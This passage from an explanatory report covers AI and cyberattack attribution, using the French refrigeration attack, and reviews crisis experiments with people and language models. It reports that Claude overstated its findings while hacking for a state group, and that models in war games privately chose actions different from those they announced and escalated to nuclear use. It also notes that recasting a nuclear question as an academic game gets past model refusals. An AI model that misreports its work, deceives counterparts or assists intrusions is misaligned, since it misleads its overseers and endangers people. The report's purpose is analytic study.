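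The attack is not a clear case of coercion either. France calls it destabilization, and no demand is publicly known. It took place during the US-Israeli war on Iran, so French officials could have read it as a warning, but they would still have had to guess what Iran wanted them to do.

The method's simplicity also made the attackers harder to identify. Investigators often compare malware with earlier samples, but here the hackers used the controllers' own functions and apparently needed no malware. A skilled group could also choose an easy attack to stay anonymous.

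### What AI does to each clue

A 2018 guide from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence sorts the evidence for attribution into five kinds: the attacker's habits, infrastructure, malware and intent, and information from outside sources. It says there is no simple or automatic way to combine them. Investigators look above all for human mistakes, such as a reused password or a server that someone forgot to hide. AI affects each kind of evidence differently.

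**Infrastructure** means the servers, domain names and internet addresses behind an attack. Hackers often reuse them because setting up new ones is tedious, and this reuse connected the French refrigerators to the scanning of water and energy equipment. AI agents could build new infrastructure for every operation and then discard it, but someone still has to rent and pay for the servers, which leaves records that the agents can't erase.

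AI weakens **code** more than any other clue to an attacker's identity. Programmers have recognizable habits, and language models can imitate or remove them. Forgery was possible before AI but easy to get wrong. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained a data header copied from a North Korean program. The security company Kaspersky exposed the forgery because the programming tools listed in the header did not match the rest of the file. An AI agent could check for such inconsistencies before releasing the malware.

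The style of AI-written code can help show which model wrote it, but it does not identify the user. In 2025 Tamas Bisztray and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five language models had written a computer program, and it was right about 95 percent of the time. This could help an investigator work out which company to ask for records. But when many groups use the same model, their code will look more alike, and attackers can try to disguise the model's style by editing the code or having a second model rewrite it.

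**Habits** include working hours, favorite tools and the order in which hackers do things. AI agents work around the clock, so activity during office hours in Tehran or Moscow is weaker evidence of where the hackers are. Investigators can instead look at the moments when a person steps in. For example, the operator who directed Vapor Panda's agents gave them instructions in Chinese.

Automated tools also leave noisy traces, so AI can make an attack easier to detect. Defenders can recognize Artex by its pace, for example. But AI can also make the attacker harder to identify. At least six groups from more than one country have used Artex, so recognizing it gives defenders little evidence of who is behind an attack.

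**Language** was never strong evidence of who carried out an attack, and AI is making it weaker. A model can write fluent English for an Iranian operator or add Farsi comments to a Russian program. The traces of Farsi in the French case would have been easy to fake even without AI, so investigators were right not to rely on them alone.

AI has the least effect on evidence from human sources and intercepted communications. In 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant and the television program Nieuwsuur reported that Dutch intelligence had hacked into the network of Cozy Bear, the Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. The Dutch also got into a security camera near the group's office and could see who went in. Rewriting malware would not have protected the Russians from that. But governments rarely publish such evidence.

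**Intent**, or motive, matters more as the technical clues weaken. This is dangerous because several states often have a motive for the same attack. Russia had obvious reasons to disrupt life in countries that arm Ukraine, which is partly why commentators suspected it in November. As the model by Baliga and colleagues predicts, a state that frequently attacks others also attracts blame for attacks it didn't carry out.

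Investigators have also used an operation's sophistication to narrow the list of suspects, since few groups could carry out a difficult one. Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind an operation, because AI lets less skilled people do what once took a team of experts. In the earlier example, four independent clues raised the probability that one suspect was guilty from 20 to 95 percent when there were five suspects. If AI increased the number of groups capable of the attack to 50, all equally likely at first, the same four clues would raise it only from 2 to 62 percent.

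This matters most for difficult attacks such as the Ukrainian blackouts. It makes no difference to the refrigeration attacks, which very many suspects could already have carried out.

### AI companies as witnesses

A company that runs a commercial AI model can see what a hacker asked the model to do, when, and from which internet address. It usually has the hacker's email address and may have payment details. Prompts can also reveal the purpose of an operation, which is rarely clear from the victim's network. OpenAI learned about the Russian hoax in Peru this way.

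Account records do not always show who sponsored an attack, because hackers can use stolen accounts, false names or a middleman who resells access. OpenAI had read the work of Russian and Iranian operators but could not say for certain who employed them. Companies also do not have to explain their conclusions, as with GTG-1002, so outsiders have to trust both the company and the government that cites it.

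Investigators' access to records also depends on where the AI company is based. American investigators can demand records from an American company, but they can hardly expect the same help from a Chinese one. If state hackers use a model hosted in their own country, their government controls access to the records.

Hackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines have no account for its developer to ban, and the developer receives none of their prompts, so it cannot tell the police what they were planning. In exchange for this privacy, the hackers give up some of the reliability of the best closed models.

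Hackers who use open-weight models can still make mistakes. Vapor Panda's agents ran mainly on such models, but the group's server exposed the agents' transcripts. Large models also need expensive hardware, and hackers who rent it leave records with the company that owns it. That company usually sees only that a customer rented the machines, whereas an AI company can search all its users' conversations for signs of an attack before the victim notices anything.

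### AI as an aid to investigators

Investigators have to compare each new attack with thousands of reports on earlier ones, and language models should be good at this. The published research is mixed. In 2025 Kyla Guru, Robert Moss and Mykel Kochenderfer had GPT-4 extract lists of attackers' techniques from forensic reports. The lists were noisy and did not match those made by human analysts very well, but a program trained on them still identified the responsible groups better than a simple baseline did.

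Emanuele Mezzi, Fabio Massacci and Katja Tuma reached a more pessimistic conclusion the same year. They tested three language models on 350 cyber threat reports and found that the models performed poorly on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Current models would presumably extract facts much more accurately. Overconfidence would still be a serious fault in attribution, because a government deciding whether to retaliate needs to know how likely it is to be wrong.

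Nanda Rani and Sandeep Kumar Shukla tried to make the reasoning behind an attribution easier to check. Their 2025 system, AURA, divides the work among several AI agents, which look up past cases and produce an explanation for attributing an attack to a particular group. The explanation helps an analyst find errors, but a model can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer.

All these systems learn from past attributions, so they may learn the same prejudices. For a program trained on reports of sabotage in Europe, Russia would be a statistically reasonable suspect in the next attack. The program might also have detected Shahid Kaveh's earlier interest in refrigerators, as Sekoia did. Whether it rated Russia or Shahid Kaveh the more likely culprit would depend on how it weighed a suspect's general record against the details of the case.

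AI may help more in finding the people behind an online persona. In early 2026 Simon Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could link anonymous accounts by comparing what their owners had written. In the best result, the models correctly linked 68 percent of accounts, and 90 percent of the links they proposed were right. The best older method linked almost none at that level of accuracy. The subjects were ordinary internet users who were not trying to hide from an intelligence service. Hackers who post as invented activists might be more careful, and they could have a model write their posts.

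None of this research shows that AI has helped a government attribute a real attack correctly. Researchers usually test their systems against published attributions, which may be wrong. A forger who knows which clues an automated system uses could also fake them.

### Knowing, proving and responding

Governments and companies often know who is responsible for an attack, or think they do, well before they say so. Microsoft had privately judged who was responsible for the refrigeration attacks at least two weeks before France spoke publicly. In its report, France also blames Iran for the attempt to hijack displays during the 2024 Olympics, which American and Israeli agencies had described publicly two years earlier.

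When a government publicly attributes an attack is a political choice. *Comment Paris a attribué à Téhéran la cyberattaque sur ses supermarchés* (Intelligence Online, 2026) reports that secret exchanges at the top of the French state contributed to the attribution. Barrot announced it minutes after the Reuters story, so the leak may have affected the timing, though France could hardly have written its report in those minutes.

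To prove its case to the public, a government needs evidence it can safely reveal. The French armed forces ministry argued in 2019 that international law does not oblige a state to publish its evidence when it blames another state. But if a government withholds its evidence, other countries have to take its word, and they may want to avoid a quarrel with Iran. A criminal court requires even more proof. Beccuau has opened a judicial investigation and requested international arrest warrants, but a trial is unlikely while the suspects stay in Iran.

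France also summoned the Iranian ambassador and asked for European sanctions. On November 16 Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the EU was preparing them (B.T.'s *EU forbereder sanktioner mod Iran efter cyberangreb i Frankrig* (2026)). She did not say whom they would target (InternetUA), and the sanctions do not appear to have taken effect by early December.

EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments, but those governments do not all have to agree that Iran was responsible. Under rules from 2019, the EU can sanction individuals and organizations for a cyberattack without formally blaming a state, and each member decides for itself whether to blame one. This makes agreement easier, but the EU still needs evidence because anyone sanctioned can challenge the decision in an EU court.

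Better attribution would do little to make such sanctions more effective. The EU already has sanctions on the Revolutionary Guards and classifies them as a terrorist organization. The United States had earlier offered rewards of up to $10 million for information about six officials, including two of the three men France named. If France's attribution is correct, neither measure stopped the unit from attacking again.

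Governments can take some measures without knowing who the attacker is. Cattler argues that they should share warnings and coordinate their defenses before they have settled who is responsible. On November 4, five days before France named Iran, the European Commission and several EU security bodies called for immediate protective measures. By then the October attack had been public for three weeks, and shops in other countries still had controllers that strangers could reach over the internet.

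## Crisis experiments with people and with language models

Real crises offer too little evidence of how governments would react to AI-enabled attacks, so researchers simulate crises. In survey experiments, people read about an attack and choose a response. In war games, teams work through a crisis, and in some recent simulations language models play the leaders. People mostly showed restraint after hacking or the loss of a machine, but they became bolder when they believed they had a secret advantage. The models' behavior varied with how researchers set up the task. At one extreme they almost never escalated, and at the other they used nuclear weapons in most games.

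### Retaliation for hacking and for physical attacks

In a 2019 study, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after a bombing, even when they judged the two attacks to be of comparable size. Their willingness to retaliate therefore didn't depend on damage alone. Kreps and Schneider described this as a firebreak, a line that escalation tends not to cross.

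Other early studies reached similar conclusions. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) reports a survey of 800 people recruited online, in which 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and only 18 percent wanted to escalate further. Jensen and Valeriano (2019), in *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, concluded from simulations and surveys that hacking gives leaders a way to respond without using military force. The Atlantic Council later cautioned that academic research does not justify such confidence in a crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals.

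Researchers disagree about how much the damage from an attack affects people's views on retaliation. In *Responding to uncertainty*, Hedgecock and Sukin (2023) varied the type of attack, its effects and its covertness, meaning the timing and certainty of attribution. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the attack, and covertness mattered most. Marcelo Leal and Paul Musgrave found that Americans chose harsher retaliation as the harm increased. According to Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II*, people chose about the same retaliation for billions of dollars in damage as for several deaths. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because people could decide whether to retaliate on one basis and how harshly on another.

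Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, separated those two decisions. They asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy to imagine an attack on American forces in Somalia that caused four military and eight civilian casualties. The attack was either a cyberattack or an armed attack, and the attacker was the Iranian army, an insurgent group sponsored by Iran, or an insurgent group with no named sponsor. Each cadet chose one response from a list that ran from doing nothing, through sanctions and hacking, to a physical attack on a state.

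A response counted as escalation if it answered hacking with physical force, or a proxy's attack with an attack on the sponsor. By this measure, 40.7 percent of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after an armed attack. But the responses to deniable attacks were milder. When the Iranian army attacked, 27 percent of cadets wanted to strike Iran physically, compared with 7 percent when the Iranian-backed group attacked, although 71 percent of the cadets who read that second version thought the group's ties to Iran were strong. Using a proxy protected Iran even when most people recognized the connection, much as Russia's denials protected Russia in Crimea.

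The scoring exaggerates the difference in how often cadets escalated. An armed attack by a state is already at the top of the list, so no response to it could count as escalation. Sukin and Hedgecock therefore worked out what would happen if cadets chose at random:

| Attack by the Iranian-backed group | Escalated | Would have escalated at random |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 54 percent | 43 percent |
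| Armed attack | 9 percent | 29 percent |

The list of options alone would produce a gap of 14 percentage points, but the actual gap was 45, so most of the effect seems real. It comes more from restraint after armed attacks than from escalation after cyberattacks.

The cadets' choices are also evidence against the idea that hacking offers a way to de-escalate. Only 12 percent answered an armed attack with a cyberattack, while about a third answered a cyberattack with physical force. However, cadets are more hawkish than civilians and would not make such a decision for a government. The experiment also used only one scenario, in which the rival had no nuclear weapons.

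### The loss of a machine and the loss of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) used war games to test whether the presence of a crew explained the different responses.

He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, which acted as planning staff for a senior American commander. In the scenario, a fictional country shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone. For the other three, it was a plane whose four crew members died. Each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

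None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team agreed. All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes, and two of them also planned to send forces across the border to recover the bodies. If three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes whatever they lost, the chance that those three would be the teams that lost a crew is one in 35.

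Seven teams is a very small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American military officers. They preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot was rescued. Deaths therefore explain only part of the difference, and the officers seem to have treated an attack on a crewed aircraft as more serious in itself.

This restraint could make attacks more frequent. Lin-Greenberg found in another war game that players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected little retaliation. He also argues in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that states are more willing to send drones into disputes. There would then be more incidents, but each would be less dangerous, the same trade-off that cheap hacking creates.

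The teams responded to what their own side had lost, so their responses do not show that attacks *by* machines provoke less anger. If an AI agent wrecked a country's servers, that country would be in the position of the teams that lost a drone, but if the agent shut down a heating plant and people froze, it would be closer to the position of the teams that lost a crew.

### Secret access to nuclear command systems

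*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) studied a much more dangerous kind of hacking. Its 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first scenario, the neighbor stirs up an uprising and takes over a border region. In the second, it invades, readies its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

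The researchers varied only two facts. Some teams had an exploit, a secret way to hack the neighbor's nuclear command system and prevent a launch. Some had a vulnerability, meaning the neighbor could do the same to them. The briefing described both hacks in nearly identical terms, as very likely to work but of uncertain duration.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
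|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41 percent | 21 percent |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| Vulnerability only | 28 percent | None |
| Neither | 28 percent | None |

In the game, vulnerability mostly encouraged restraint, although many strategists had expected the vulnerable teams to be the quickest to use their weapons. Some players held back because they doubted that their weapons would work. The teams with an exploit were bolder, and in the second scenario more than 80 percent of them used it, often to prepare for air or naval strikes on the neighbor's nuclear forces.

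Players were also more confident than the briefing justified. Just over 30 percent of the teams without an exploit still planned to attack the neighbor's command system. AI could encourage the same mistake. Claude often overstated its findings when it hacked for the Chinese group GTG-1002. A government that believed a similarly overstated report about a rival's command system might act as boldly as the teams that had an exploit.

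Vulnerability led some teams to give lower-level commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons, or to plan to automate the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the neighbor had only hacked the command system. Under that order, an intrusion meant for spying could start a nuclear war if someone mistook it for an attack.

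Only about 9 percent of teams, or about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the difference between 21 and 11 percent is uncertain. The researchers also deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. Players wrote their plans without an opponent who could respond, so the game shows what people would try first but not how the crisis would end.

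### AI as a threat and as an adviser

A country may automate its weapons partly to frighten its rivals. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether this works in survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the British public, published in 2025. In a scenario where Russia invades Estonia, respondents found a nuclear threat more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because leaders could not easily change their minds. The automated threat also made people more willing to back down. Automation could therefore be useful for coercion, though leaders' difficulty in changing course also makes it dangerous.

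People may also trust AI advice too much or too little. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them revise their answers after advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among the most knowledgeable. Governments therefore cannot assume that a short training course will make officials appropriately skeptical, because it may lead them to trust AI too much.

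Identifying an aircraft is much simpler than choosing how to respond to sabotage. Researchers can check the aircraft's identity, but they can't replay a crisis to see whether the adviser was right. They have therefore put language models in the leaders' place to see what the models would recommend.

### Language models in the leader's chair

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran one of the first such studies in 2024, in which each of five models controlled fictional countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons, and that none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

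In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on much, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. The models were also poor at imitating different kinds of people. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices.

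Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, let the crisis run for many turns, so that each side could build a reputation and exploit it. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation and its rival's intentions.
2. It predicted the rival's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do and privately chose what it would actually do.
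4. The program applied both choices at once. Occasionally it replaced one with a harsher action to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number, up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. A game counted as reaching a given level if a model's highest-numbered action passed the number for that level.

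| Model | Nuclear threats or alerts | Battlefield use of nuclear weapons | Threats against the rival's homeland | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 percent | 86 percent | 64 percent | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 percent | 79 percent | 29 percent | 7 percent |
| GPT-5.2 | 93 percent | 64 percent | 36 percent | 14 percent |

Each model's percentages come from only 14 plays, counting both sides of its game against itself, so the 7 percent is a single play. The last column makes GPT-5.2 look the most dangerous because it counts outcomes rather than decisions. In both of its all-out wars, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of force, and the program's accidents raised it to all-out war. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately.

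The models never made a concession, even when they were losing, although the list of actions included eight, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9 percent of choices. Threats led to a stronger response more often than to compliance, which suggests that a government advised by AI could be hard to coerce with threats alone.

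GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 17 percent of plays without a deadline and in all plays with one. In one game it acted with restraint for 18 turns, then launched a broad nuclear campaign just before time ran out. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of backing away from its threats.

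If the six wins had fallen at random across those 12 games, all of them would have landed in games with deadlines only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, some of which also threatened a leader's survival, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other features of the scenarios. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may behave differently.

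### How the set-up changes the answer

Other tests have produced almost the opposite result. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) gave models geopolitical scenarios in which they could negotiate, match the rival's move or escalate. When the scenario described the situation in terms of losses, the models took more risk, as people tend to do, but they usually went no further than matching. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

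Differences between the two tasks could explain this. A model that makes one decision and sees an option labeled "negotiate" has an obvious moderate choice. Payne's models had to beat an opponent over many turns, and every game ended with a winner and a loser. Framing the task as a contest may partly explain why they refused to concede, since a player who has been asked to win has little reason to surrender. Real governments usually have several goals, including staying out of a war.

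The way a question is framed can determine whether a model answers it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike? Try Asking It in Japanese* (2026) found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. All nine models answered when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. In the game, each model chooses a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a nuclear launch. Every model receives the same history up to the tenth round, and only the language of the prompt varies.

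A refusal in a safety test is weak evidence of what a model would do in a ministry's planning software, which might present the same choice as a list of numbered options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. The benchmark repeats each question and shuffles the order of the answers so that a model's preference for the first answer is not mistaken for a strategy.

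This sensitivity can also be useful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* reused the design of an earlier war game and substantially reduced escalation with two simple measures that any user could apply. The violence seen in the early studies is therefore not a fixed property of language models. But the finding also suggests that a user can make a model more aggressive with a few changes, perhaps without meaning to.

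The results also depend on how researchers score each action. On Payne's scale, battlefield use of nuclear weapons starts at 450 and threats against the rival's homeland start at 850, so a model that only threatens the homeland scores higher than one that has already used a nuclear weapon on the battlefield. That order may be reasonable if the threat brings all-out war closer, but a researcher who cared most about deaths so far would reverse it, which would make Claude's typical peak of about 850 look less alarming.

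### Comparing people with models

In Schneider and colleagues' harsher scenario, 9 percent of human teams used nuclear weapons, while Payne's models used them in 64 to 86 percent of plays. The length of the games could account for much of this difference. Each human team wrote a single plan for that scenario, but Payne's games lasted almost 16 turns on average. A player with a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 15 turns would have a 76 percent chance of using them at least once. This is only a rough check, because real players' choices would not be independent from turn to turn.

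The reasons people gave are harder to dismiss. Many players said they would do almost anything to avoid nuclear war, and one "head of state" who pushed for a nuclear strike reported that teammates had overruled and impeached them. Payne found that the taboo against nuclear use did little to restrain his models. His models also made decisions alone, without teammates who could overrule them. A fairer test would have several models, or models and people together, debate before they act.

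People and models behave alike in some ways. Both respond to the kind of act as well as the damage, so a cyberattack, a downed drone or a differently worded threat changes their decisions. Both are more willing to threaten with nuclear weapons than to use them, and 81 percent of human teams went on nuclear alert in the harsher scenario. Both can also be overconfident. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to victory, mistook GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness and lost when GPT-5.2 escalated. The human teams with an exploit took a similar risk by relying on an advantage they could not check.

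Agreement between experiments with people and experiments with language models is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models learn from what people have written, including books on nuclear strategy. A model may repeat a famous argument about escalation that isn't true of real leaders.

### One incident and years of pressure

Almost all the human experiments present a single incident, whereas Europe has faced hundreds of suspected Russian acts since 2022. Some responses suggest that participants would react more strongly to repeated incidents. One team that lost a drone threatened to use force if it happened again. A cadet who did not want to punish Iran for one proxy attack favored stronger action "if they continue with similar behavior". Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated drone losses to bring harsher responses, especially from a country with few drones.

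People could also get used to constant attacks, and an experiment with one incident cannot show which effect is stronger. Researchers could test this fairly easily by telling some participants that the attack is the first and others that it is the fiftieth. Payne's games come closest to a long contest, but their deadlines and winners make them a poor model of a campaign with no obvious end.

Players in a war game don't risk losing a relative or an election, which might make them more reckless than real leaders. But they might also be calmer, because they don't feel the anger that follows a real attack or hear voters demand revenge. The difference between two versions of the same experiment is therefore more trustworthy than the level of escalation in either one. Lin-Greenberg's games are decent evidence that losing a crew provokes a stronger response than losing a drone, but they cannot show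 how often a real government would order strikes.

A simulation is realistic in that a language model bears no consequences there or in real use. But it leaves out the official who reads the model's advice and would have to bear the consequences.

### AI advice at speed

A government that faces thousands of intrusions, fires and drone sightings a year has good reason to let AI sort through them, suggest who is responsible and propose responses. But even a system that recommended escalation only once in 700 decisions, as in the most reassuring of these tests, would do so about once a week if it judged 100 incidents a day. Officials would have to recognize the bad recommendation among hundreds of sensible ones. In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people who knew a little about AI were inclined to trust it too much.

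The description of an incident would also affect the advice. If software labels a warehouse fire a "suspected hostile attack", the label pushes the model toward treating it as one. A ministry could partly guard against this by running each case several times with different wording and treating disagreement between the answers as a reason to wait, but this would not remove a bias that all the answers share. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites a test based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favored Western countries and disfavored Russia.

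The speed of AI advice is its main attraction and may also be its main danger. Payne's results suggest that a model that looks passive in tests without a deadline can become aggressive when it has one. A government that tested its adviser only without deadlines could underestimate how aggressive it would be under one. Many of the deadlines would also be unnecessary. Defenders may have only minutes to disconnect a hacked power plant, but they rarely need to retaliate that quickly, and France took four weeks to name a culprit for the first refrigeration attack. A government could let AI block intrusions immediately and still wait for an investigation before retaliating.

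The governments that feel most vulnerable would find that separation hardest to maintain. The players who automated nuclear launch did so because they feared a hacker would cut them off from their own weapons. If cheap AI hacking makes more governments fear this, some may automate the launch decision before any crisis begins. An intrusion that would once have led to a diplomatic protest could then trigger an automated response.
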